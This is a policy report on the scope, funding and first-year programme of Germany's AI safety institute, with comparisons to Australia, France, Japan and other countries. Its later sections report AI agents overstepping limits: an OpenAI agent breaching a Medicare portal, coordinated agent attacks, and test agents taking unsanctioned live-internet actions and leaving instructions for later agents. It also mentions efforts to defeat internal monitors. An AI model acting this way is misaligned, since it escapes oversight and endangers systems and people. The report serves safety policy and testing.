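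Fox and Leicht limited their institute to three aims: spotting new trends in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and researching AI-enabled threats to national security. They explicitly excluded the general social effects of AI. The think tank Kira adds in its lobbying register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the institute should eventually have access to classified material.

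Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a much wider mandate. Wählisch reports that it would include privacy, ethics and human oversight, along with the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. He describes the choice as between a specialist laboratory for frontier threats and a public institution that examines how AI affects people across society.

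Bitkom's main argument against the wider institution is that other bodies are already responsible for those subjects. That is a good reason not to move their legal duties to the institute, but the institute could still run technical tests when an authority asks for them. The authorities would then choose the questions, so it still would not be the institution the DFKI researchers want.

A later proposal would change the institute's role more than the threats it studies. For the government's digital summit in early November, TÜV AI.Lab and its partner the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, called for binding requirements for independent testing of frontier models before they reach the market. Testing would begin during development and continue throughout a model's life. The institute would help secure access, and qualified testing organisations could carry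 out the technical evaluations. TÜV companies could earn money from this work. The plan depends on access to developers' training processes, which voluntary cooperation has rarely provided, so it would probably need new law.

### Money and legal form

Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. In 2025, Fox and Leicht suggested about €60 million a year. Both based their figures on the British institute's budget. Britain has since announced a large increase, so matching it would now cost more.

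These are large sums for the digital ministry. Its draft core budget for 2027 is €1.44 billion, with €76.8 million for staff, according to the Bundestag's *Mehr Geld für digitalpolitische Vorhaben* (2026). Bitkom's long-term figure, which also covers equipment, is about 5% of that core budget and nearly as much as the ministry's staff budget.

Bitkom would release the money in stages, as the institute recruits leading experts. It thinks the institute should first hire a technical director with an international reputation, who would then attract the rest. Staged funding would discourage the institute from filling posts with whoever is available. However, good candidates may hesitate to join an institute whose later funding depends on whether others accept too.

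German pay rules are another obstacle. Bodies that receive federal money normally can't pay staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Bitkom and KIRA therefore want the institute to be a federally owned limited company (GmbH) that is exempt from this rule. Pralle and colleagues also favour a company and point to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. By law, SPRIND can approve higher pay itself where there are compelling reasons and carry 30% of its annual federal allocation across financial years.

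The freedom comes mostly from SPRIND's special law, as Pralle and colleagues acknowledge, so founding a company without such a law would achieve much less. The company would not be independent of politicians either, because the government, as sole owner, would appoint its director and could give it instructions. Wählisch wants stable funding, public research priorities and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings, and a founding law could provide for these too.

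### Whether regulators would deter developers

Pralle and colleagues argue that an unclear scope makes it harder for developers to decide whether to share unreleased models with the institute. A developer wants to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or with a body that may later be given regulatory tasks. This is hard to judge because the German government has promised to widen the institute's mandate without setting its limits.

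The argument is about uncertainty over what the institute will cover, so it shouldn't count against a wide mandate as such. A developer could plan for an institute that openly covered cyber, biology and privacy but had no enforcement role. It would have more trouble planning for one that covered only cyber this year and might cover anything next year. Industry associations use the same concern to argue for a narrow mandate, but they also have an interest in an institute that examines fewer of their members' products.

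The second argument concerns the hosts. The Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA) is taking on a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Pralle and colleagues describe how this could discourage a developer from voluntarily giving the institute any confidential information about a model. If BNetzA learned of the information, it could ask the European Commission to use its powers against the company, which the Act allows where this is necessary and proportionate for BNetzA's supervisory work.

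The BSI has enforcement powers too, and its president, Claudia Plattner, wants stricter rules. In October she said that the big AI companies paid far too little attention to security, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She called for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments, with a body to check compliance, and warned that companies might face liability for uncontrolled attacks by their systems. She may well be right, but a company's lawyers would notice that she runs one of the institute's two hosts. The BSI has stated that the institute will not regulate.

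Pralle and colleagues describe the deterrent effect as a risk but cite no company that refused access because of it. The British institute has no regulatory powers and still had trouble getting new models in September 2026, after a request from the White House. Separation from regulators may therefore ease a company's own fears, but it can't protect Germany from a decision by the US government.

As a remedy, Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the BSI and BNetzA, without confidential details about particular developers. This would be difficult in the first phase, when the two agencies provide the institute's core, because officials who test a model would still know the results when they do regulatory work. The agencies would need separate staff and files for testing and regulation, and a written ban on using test data for enforcement.

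A strict ban conflicts with a need that Wählisch identifies. If the institute finds that a model is seriously dangerous, somebody has to be able to act. He wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand corrections, and when the BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must be involved. None of these bodies could get a dangerous flaw fixed if the institute told them only that "some models" have it.

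The two positions are compatible if the exceptions are narrow and public. The institute could keep ordinary results confidential but pass on specific evidence of an immediate danger to life or critical infrastructure, after giving the developer a short time to respond. Some companies might still refuse to take part, but if the institute promised never to pass anything on, its access would lose much of its purpose.

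### The case for existing agencies

Germany could start quickly because it used the BSI and BNetzA. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly described the institute's core as operational in early August, about two months after the Security Council's decision. The core was already in contact with the French and British institutes and the AI Office. A new company with its own founding law would have taken longer to set up, and German organisations needed advice about existing models.

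The BSI had already been doing some of this work, and it represented Germany at an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. It can also issue warnings based on its test results, so it can use its findings from the start. BNetzA coordinates the AI Act's enforcement with established authorities such as the financial regulator Bafin. Those contacts could be useful if a test showed that a model was unsafe for banks.

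A small start also lets the government find out what is missing before it commits tens of millions of euros a year. Bitkom itself warns against duplicating the two agencies, and even a separate institute would have to work closely with both. These advantages are greatest in the first year or so, before the institute's staff and equipment become specialised in what a cyber agency and a market regulator need.

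The institute's location is also temporary. Its first phase is in Berlin, close to the ministries it is meant to advise. The state of Saarland wants the second phase to be in Saarbrücken, citing the city's cluster of AI and security research centres, and has offered to pay the rent for a time.

### Applying the ranking factors

Attacks involving AI already affect German companies. TÜV-Verband's *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* reports a survey, conducted with the BSI, of more than 500 companies with at least 20 employees. Over the previous year, 17% recorded an attack or attempted fraud that involved or may have involved AI, though only 6% had a confirmed case. Of the affected companies, 90% named phishing emails, which don't require a frontier model. But 40% reported automated scripts that search for weaknesses and adapt as they go, which is closer to what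 cyber evaluations measure.

How much harm the institute could prevent depends on what companies do with its warnings. The BSI expects attackers to exploit known flaws faster, so warnings should become more useful. But among companies that use AI or plan to, only 11% have procedures for AI-related incidents, and 43% rely on their general security procedures. The institute would therefore need to devote some effort to advice that an ordinary company can follow.

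The institute would add moderately to Germany's existing cyber work. The BSI had not itself tested Mythos, so a team that tests models would fill a gap, especially if it tested attacks on the equipment of German hospitals, banks and factories instead of repeating British tests. The institute would also need fewer new staff for this work because it could draw on the BSI's specialists.

Loss of control deserves a higher priority than the June decision suggests, because responsibility for it currently falls between two agencies and a team studying it could share much of the cyber team's equipment. The institute can study intrusions that have already happened without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

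German expertise on biological and chemical weapons could contribute a good deal, but the work is most useful with access to models before release. Until Germany has that access, it could assign one or two people to the threat from these weapons, who would work with health and defence authorities and partner institutes.

On discrimination, privacy and the use of AI at work, the institute can contribute most by giving technical help when asked. These comparisons favour starting with a cyber team that also studies what AI agents do without instruction, and announcing now which threats the institute will add in the second phase. This conclusion depends heavily on the BSI's plans. If the BSI intends to build its own large team for testing models, the institute would add more by starting with loss of control.

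### What remained undecided

On 27 October 2026 the government intended to build the institute step by step but still had no concrete plans for its long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). As the digital summit opened a few days later, Henrich's *Auf der Suche nach einem "einfacheren" Regelwerk für KI* still described the institute as under construction.

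The government had not yet decided on the legal form, the final location, the limits of the second phase, which models to test, or who must act on a serious finding. It had no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, according to mobiFlip, although regular assessments of frontier models are central to Bitkom's proposal.

The funding is also hard to trace. The government has set aside up to €250 million for a framework contract for secure AI platform services, but this is separate from the institute's budget. In November, netzpolitik.org reported in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* that the core budget for 2027 did not show how much the government would spend on AI or how it would divide the money. The digital ministry did not answer the outlet's request for a breakdown.

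## How other countries' institutes began

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, about six months before Germany's National Security Council decided to found one. Australia too had to decide how much a small staff should cover, and it made the institute mainly an adviser to the country's existing regulators. Other governments began by funding university research, writing guidance for companies, or testing how well models behave in languages other than English.

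### From watchdog to adviser in Australia

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton (2025) said the institute would assess AI capabilities, share information across government and advise where laws might need updating. They also promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* interpreted this as a plan for an industry watchdog, but noted that the government had not explained what the capability would be.

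Within three months, the institute no longer had a compliance role. In a February 2026 brief, officials wrote that it would have no statutory powers, would not enforce the law and would not advise the public. The brief is one of the ministerial papers in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law.

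The most likely reason is that it had no general AI law to enforce. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, describes how the government abandoned a plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation. It decided instead to rely on existing laws, which other regulators already enforce.

The institute is a branch of the industry department, with A$29.8 million for its first four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. It has four teams:

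- one looks for emerging risks and tracks real harms;
- one tests advanced models;
- one advises agencies and works with outside experts and the intelligence services;
- one handles requests from regulators and tracks whether they act on the risks it has reported.

Half the teams therefore work on getting findings used. This should raise *r*, the scoring formula's term for the share of harm that evidence can avert, but it leaves fewer people to produce the evidence.

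### The first detailed account, in July 2026

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, listed three goals for the institute at a conference in Sydney in July 2026 (*AI Safety Forum*). The goals were to test new models and applications, help regulators respond to AI risks, and influence how other countries develop and govern AI.

He divided the risks into two groups. Existing regulators would lead on everyday harms, such as unsafe medical devices, surveillance of workers and chatbots that are bad for children. The institute would help the government understand frontier risks, including biological weapons, mass persuasion and, "above all", AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. He wanted neither group to crowd out the other, but he did not rank them. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who heads the institute, told the same conference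 that it would work on both, with particular attention to harms that affect marginalised people.

Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. He did not name the models or give results. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and CSIRO, the national science agency, among the institute's partners. It also mentions agreements with unnamed frontier developers. The department had planned to have its own testing capability by 30 April 2026, but Charlton did not make clear how much of the testing the institute could do without its partners.

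The institute also had help from its British and Canadian counterparts, which gave it access to their testing methods and expertise under agreements signed in May 2026. The British agreement also covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and in defence, and allows staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

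### Agents that belong to different organisations

The institute's first publication, on 10 August 2026, was a report on multi-agent systems rather than on its own tests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations deal with one another. The department commissioned the report from researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

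A shop's agent might order stock from a supplier's agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent. If one of them passes on a false delivery date or a malicious instruction, the others may act on it, and no company can see the whole chain. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where drivers who all obey the rules can still cause a jam. Reid and colleagues set out three tiers of deployment and match selected risks with controls and the people who can apply them. Their framework can help a company decide which safeguards to consider, but because it is analytical, it can't show how often each one would fail.

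The institute could publish so soon after opening because it took over a subject and a contractor that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources already had. The department's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), also by the Gradient Institute, identified six ways in which groups of agents can fail, four months before ministers announced the new institute.

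The subject suits Australia because the research needs no access to unreleased models. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary committee says that in June, American export controls briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies from the most advanced models. The subject also looked timely after OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face in July. But those agents all belonged to one company, which could have monitored and stopped them, so the attack is only partly an example of the problem Reid and colleagues studied.

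On the same day, the National AI Centre, which advises Australian businesses on using AI, published an introduction for companies, *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026). Because the centre does this work, the institute does not have to run a public advice service.

### Alignment research with CSIRO

CSIRO leads the institute's other early project, with support from the institute and British partners. The project explores how people can oversee highly capable AI systems and check their work when there is too much of it to read. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026. The institute has also joined the Alignment Project, the research fund Britain launched in 2025. AISI reports that the fund has grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 grant recipients.

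A small institute can contribute to a hard problem with few resources by supporting other people's research, and get to know the researchers in the process. It can also easily overstate its own achievements when it does this. A joint statement by six ministers, including Rowland and Wells, in *AI Consumer safety priorities* was careful not to. It described the testing as having "commenced", the CSIRO partnerships as "established", and only the multi-agent project as "finalised".

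### Criticism of the institute's budget and remit

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, welcomed Australia's institute but asked whether its budget was large enough for the range of issues it faces. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) compared its funding with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, A$11 million a year for Singapore's and A$50 million over five years for Canada's.

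Few countries will match Britain's spending, so Canada and Singapore are more useful comparisons for Australia. Australia's institute gets about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a quarter less than Canada's and a third less than Singapore's. Assuming each post costs A$250,000 a year including equipment, that budget pays for about 30 people. A staff of that size could do useful work on one or two threats, but probably could not test frontier models, track everyday harms, advise every regulator and represent Australia abroad at the same time.

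Fraser made the same complaint about money and called for a clearer remit, more independence and stronger powers to hold companies accountable. The prime minister was setting up an Office of AI in his own department, and Fraser could not tell how it would relate to the institute. He also objected that the safety priorities in the six ministers' statement were mostly old policies that had been neglected for months or years.

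The statement lists five priorities, including a legal duty of care for digital services, privacy reform and rules for automated decisions in government. Ministers outside the industry department lead all five. This supports Fraser's complaint that nobody is clearly in charge of the whole agenda. It is also a reason for the institute to leave these subjects to those ministers, since its testers can help them without drafting privacy law.

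His point about independence is harder to answer. The institute is a branch of a department that also promotes the AI industry, and it has little protection if its findings embarrass the minister. But being a branch let it open within months, using the department's staff and contracts. A duty to publish most of its results would give it some protection without requiring a new legal body.

### What changed after the Medicare breach

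In his July speech Charlton urged action while AI's unintended behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab", but an OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent did not reach sensitive personal data. Even with many more testers, the institute could still have been unaware of the breach, because OpenAI had no legal duty to report it promptly.

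On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose heavy penalties. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that companies would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models. According to Information Age, the institute would carry out those evaluations.

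The institute may therefore get a role in compliance, as technical adviser to a separate regulator, a year after ministers first promised it one. This would meet part of Fraser's demand for stronger powers, and it resembles the arrangement that British MPs have proposed. However, the government was still writing the legislation in November, and it had set the institute's budget without allowing for these duties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to test the models and investigate serious incidents would come from.

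### Institutes built from existing bodies

France relied more on existing organisations than Australia did. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues described a French AI Evaluation Center as part of a national policy that emphasised innovation more than British and American policy did. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, the government brought four existing bodies together as INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. The four are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that provides data expertise to regulators. Their announced tasks were to analyse national-security risks, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models.

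France built its institute from four existing organisations, which immediately gave it experienced testers and a cyber agency. But the staff still answer to those organisations, each of which has its own priorities. Germany has a similar difficulty with two agencies. The French arrangement is better suited to developing new tests because it includes a measurement laboratory and a research institute.

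In May 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that the centre was funded by a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, more than a year before anyone had founded an AI safety institute. The centre's stated work included evaluating AI systems, designing safer models and checking the reliability of AI-generated content. At the end of 2024, Digital Watch found too little public information to assess what the centre had done.

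Canada put most of its effort into research. The government set aside C$50 million in April 2024 and opened the institute that November under its innovation department. CIFAR, a research organisation, funds projects researchers propose, while the National Research Council works on questions the government chooses. The institute was a founding backer of the Alignment Project in July 2025. According to Digital Watch, it was also meant to support the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. A research funder could continue without the law more easily than an institute that had hired staff to enforce it.

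South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, presented it as a partner for Korean companies rather than a regulator. Korea has since passed a general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, so the institute now works alongside binding rules.

India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop AI. It chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central body coordinates work at universities and other partners. The government wanted research that used Indian data and reflected the country's many languages and social conditions. A few months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had noted that Indian discussions of AI centred on health, education and agriculture, although people there also recognised that safety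 was important. India is not a member of the international network of institutes.

### Guidance first in Japan

Japan's institute began in February 2024 under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. It planned no research and development of its own and instead surveyed methods for evaluating AI safety and wrote guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide to evaluating AI systems and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its later plans included tools against disinformation and a place where companies could test their systems.

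Many of the institute's members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry, according to Digital Watch. This brings in people who know how companies use AI, and it costs less than hiring them full-time. But these members may be reluctant to recommend something that would be expensive for their employers, so the institute needs to publish their interests and let outsiders comment on drafts.

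The table compares the seven starting points. The outputs of the French, Singaporean and Korean institutes include a joint multilingual test led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the test. The test's page is dated 10 February 2025, less than two weeks after France announced INESIA, so the French contribution almost certainly began before the institute existed.

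| Country | Host | First emphasis | Early output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Industry department | Testing models and helping regulators | Commissioned report on interacting agents |
| France | Four existing bodies | Evaluation, national security, support for regulation | Joint multilingual test |
| Canada | Innovation department | Research through two partners | Funding for alignment research |
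| Japan | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Guidance and standards | Guides to evaluation and red teaming |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research on testing and trustworthy AI | Joint multilingual test |
| South Korea | Public electronics laboratory | Research and help for companies | Joint multilingual test |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Research suited to Indian data and languages | University research projects |

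### Local conditions behind the choices

Most frontier models come from American companies, not from companies in these seven countries. That makes research on interacting agents, languages or deployed products more attractive, because much of it can use public models. But The Indian Express points out that Britain has no major AI developer either, and its institute still began by testing models before release. Money and early relationships with the companies can partly make up for the lack of a domestic developer.

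France made its existing cyber agency part of its institute, while Australia's existing cyber agency works with its institute as a partner. Both institutes therefore have less reason to build a large cyber team of their own.

Languages matter most in countries such as India and Singapore, where people use several and a model may behave differently in each. Japan has a large industry that uses AI without developing frontier models and needs practical guidance, which helps explain its choice. In Australia, many regulators share responsibility for AI, and each may need technical help but be too small to hire its own model testers.

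These conditions make the choices understandable but do not prove them right. Governments also chose work they could announce quickly and work their existing organisations already did. Singapore had a trust centre, and Canada had a strong research funding system. Either country might have chosen differently with the same budget but no existing institutions to build on.

### Standards, deployed systems or languages

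Writing standards is the easiest way to begin. It needs no secure computers or permission from developers, and one good guide can help hundreds of companies. But it is hard to know whether the guide has made anything safer. Akiko Murakami, who directed the Japanese institute, acknowledged at a 2024 conference that the speed of AI development made it hard to set conventional performance targets. An institute that writes guidance but does no testing also relies on other people's evidence, and may keep recommending a safeguard after new models have learned to get round it. It should therefore have at least a few people to test its advice on current models.

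An institute that tests deployed systems has a user for its findings from the start. If a health regulator asks whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, the answer could lead to a correction or a ban. The institute can often get access through the hospital that uses the system, without negotiating with the model's developer. But each result applies to one product in one setting, and the institute could spend all its time on requests and miss a new ability in the underlying model. It might limit requests to a fixed share of staff time and favor those that would produce test methods other regulators could reuse.

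Testing models in local languages is probably the clearest way for a small institute to add to what other institutes do. American and British testers work mainly in English, and few of them could judge whether a model's answer in Tamil is dangerous or merely clumsy. A small institute can find people with the necessary skills locally, and it can start with public models. Translation may make a request less natural or less harmful, and a model that marks the answers may be weak in the language, so native speakers have to write some of the requests and check a sample of the marks.

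Testing a model in a neglected language can reduce severe risks as well as local ones. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees in another language, anyone with a translation tool can exploit the gap. A developer that learns of the gap can improve the safeguards for all its users.

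## Turning priorities into a first-year programme

After choosing a first threat, an institute has to write down the question it will answer, get access to models, hire a technical lead, divide the work with other agencies, run an evaluation, deliver the result and review its priorities. Each task depends on earlier ones, but they overlap. For example, the technical lead should help negotiate access, because a lawyer may not realise that five days with a model are too few to evaluate it.

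### Writing the question

The first section after the introduction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers defining objectives and selecting tests. A useful objective names a decision, the person who will make it and a date. For example, a test can help establish whether a model that criminals can download could break into a typical hospital network without an expert's help, but not how dangerous AI is for hospitals overall. The health ministry might agree beforehand to cut the time hospitals have to install urgent security updates from 30 days to seven if the model could break in.

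The ministry also needs to know how to interpret failed attacks. If a model fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, so a ministry that wants more reassurance has to pay for more attempts.

The institute can take a narrow question from one agency or a broad one from a minister, such as which dangerous abilities are growing fastest. An agency with a decision pending can use the answer to a narrow question immediately. A broad question suits a government about to write a law better, though answering it takes several teams and seldom produces a clear result. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the institute should rewrite the question before it tests anything.

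### Getting access to models

An institute can get evidence about models in four ways, which suit different work.

| Route | What the institute can do | What it misses | Good first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Test a product as customers receive it | Abilities that safeguards hide; any danger before release | Refusals in local languages; products that ministries use |
| Open-weight models | Retrain the model, remove its safeguards, repeat tests at will | The newest abilities | Training the team; threats from criminals |
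| A partner's results | Learn about models it cannot obtain | The chance to check the work or ask a different question | Minimum coverage of other threats |
| Pre-deployment access | Warn the developer and the government before release | Whatever the agreement leaves out, often time | Threats that the developer is best placed to stop |

Pre-deployment access varies greatly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how deeply testers can examine a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine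 the whole model and retrain it. The time allowed ranges from less than a week, as AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to more than 20 working days.

Even black-box access before release can be much better than public access, because the developer can switch off safeguards that hide what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update. They would give testers grey-box access after a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the release decision depends on the test results. An institute that asks only for the access each model warrants may find it easier to get white-box access when it needs it.

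Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access from the first day. The institute can therefore examine such a model more deeply than most developers would allow with an unreleased one.

The main choice is whether to start with the models already available or wait for an agreement with a developer. Waiting is reasonable if the question is about unreleased models and an agreement is close. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to let the American and British institutes test models before release, and that Microsoft planned to work with other institutes too. But a new institute outside the United States should expect delays, because the US government has its own tests to complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White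 House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities.

A month later, the White House asked two companies to hold models back from the British. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior American official who defended the request by saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Washington later reversed the request, but a first-year plan shouldn't depend on such decisions. If the institute has negotiated for three months without testing anything, it should begin with an open model.

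### How dependence on developers can bias the work

An institute that needs a developer's permission for access may drift towards subjects the developer is happy to discuss. Microsoft's agreement with AISI covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. These are reasonable subjects, but Microsoft helped choose them. Voluntary access can also extend to subjects that are less comfortable for developers. In July 2026, for example, AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use.

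The institute may also soften its criticism. Wählisch argues that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully could lose that company's cooperation, while the company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found. He gives no example of a softened finding. AISI's experience with OpenAI is mildly reassuring, because AISI published the unflattering simulation results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and by December had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A new institute with less standing might be more cautious.

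The access agreement can reduce both risks. It should let the developer correct factual errors and remove secrets, but not change the conclusions. It should also let the institute publish a summary of its findings whenever the company cites its tests. The institute can report each year which models it asked for and which it received, and keep at least one project that doesn't need a developer's help. If every project uses a model that a friendly company offered, or drafts regularly become milder after company review, the institute has become too dependent on developers.

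### Hiring the technical lead

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the British technology department employed one AI researcher, according to AISI. It took almost a year to build a team of more than 30. Britain had a large budget and the prime minister's support, so few countries will hire faster.

A government can appoint either a prominent researcher or someone who has built and run secure systems to lead the technical work. A prominent researcher attracts other specialists and gets developers to listen, which matters most to an institute starting from nothing. A good engineering manager may be more useful to an institute that already has experts on loan from other agencies. Britain's AI Safety Institute divided the role among several research directors and a chief technology officer. It also appointed leads for particular areas of work, such as Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist,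 for societal impacts.

Partners can do some of the work while the institute hires. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine outside organisations that worked with the British taskforce in its first months, including RAND and Redwood Research. But someone on the permanent staff has to be able to judge the partners' work. The lead's appointment has probably gone wrong if, after six months, they still spend most of the week in ministerial meetings or have hired only people from the same speciality.

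### Dividing the work at home

Before testing starts, the institute needs a short written agreement with each body that will contribute to the work or use it. In the hospital example, the institute would run the models, the cyber agency would review the simulated network and warn hospitals, and the health ministry would describe the hospitals' equipment and set the deadline for updates. If a regulator has powers over the developers, the agreement should also specify which findings the institute may pass to the regulator and which it will keep confidential.

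The institute should lead testing when no other agency has model testers. If the cyber agency already has a good team, that agency should lead and the institute should contribute methods or unusual models. The arrangement has failed if two bodies ask the same developer for the same model, or if a warning passes through three offices and nobody is obliged to answer it.

The agreement should also cover emergencies, including when officials should tell the public about a dangerous fault, a question Wählisch raises. An institute that first considers this after finding such a fault will lose time it may need to respond.

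### Specialising through joint tests

Institutes can also divide work between countries. In 2024 CSIS thought it too early to give each member of the international network a speciality and advised them to do a few projects well. By July 2025 the members had completed three joint testing exercises. The second was the multilingual test that Singapore, Japan and Britain led.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members shared the work of the third exercise, which tested AI agents. The United States was the only member that did not take part, although the others used its software for one of the cyber tests. Singapore led one half of the exercise and Britain led the other. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also credits Japan with a leading role.

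Singapore's half tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Singapore ran the main tests, France and South Korea ran variations, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two models acted as the agents. Two others marked the agents' behaviour, and people then marked it too.

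The marking models were unreliable. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than people, and in one case classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An institute that uses automatic marking in a language its staff can't read will probably report that models are safer than they are. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how safely the agents behaved in different languages, so the exercise doesn't support the common assumption that models are always safest in English.

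The EU AI Office ran the cyber tests with two other members, Britain and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The testers repeatedly gave two open models the same hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, but the choice of test mattered a great deal. One model used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder test, yet doubling the limit barely improved its results. AISI later showed that raising such limits can change a model's measured ability, so an institute should recheck its settings as models improve.

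The network treated the exercise mainly as a lesson in method, but the exercise also showed that agents mishandled private data even when nobody was attacking them. Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), then published a joint test of that problem in June 2026. Following up a finding in this way is probably a better way to specialise than assigning subjects in advance, because the two institutes already knew the problem existed and had worked together on it.

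A new institute can lead a joint test, contribute part of one or use the results. In its first year it will usually gain most by contributing something few others can, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks. It has taken on too much if translating other countries' tests leaves it no time to answer its own minister's question.

### Knowledge a country can't safely borrow

Partners will lend a new institute test software, methods and general results about models. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

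An institute can't rely on foreign partners for knowledge of its own country's weak points. A British cyber range won't include the old scanner that every regional hospital in another country still uses, and a foreign tester may not recognise a convincing fraud in the local language. Partners may also withhold national-security secrets, and CSIS warned that institutes could also face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

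The institute also needs a few people who can rerun a partner's test and find its mistakes. Otherwise it can't tell whether a reassuring result comes from a safe model or from a bad test. Partners also have their own priorities. According to NIST (2026), the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The centre is unlikely to prioritise questions about another country's hospitals, though that is no reason to distrust its measurements.

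### Running the first evaluation safely

For its first evaluation, a team is usually better off repeating a published test than trying something new, because it can compare its result with a partner's and discover its own errors. A new test makes sense when no existing one comes close to the agency's question. If the team's result is far from the partner's and nobody can explain why, the team isn't ready to design its own tests. Two free tools from AISI can save a small team some work. One stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and the other helps people follow what an agent did.

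Tests of agents also need strict safety conditions, and the best guide to them is UK AISI's failure in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in ten of which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code in the most serious case, and the institute found no resulting harm.

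The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour. The ten runs can't be used to estimate a failure rate for either model. They were not independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits.

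The incident suggests several conditions for a new institute:

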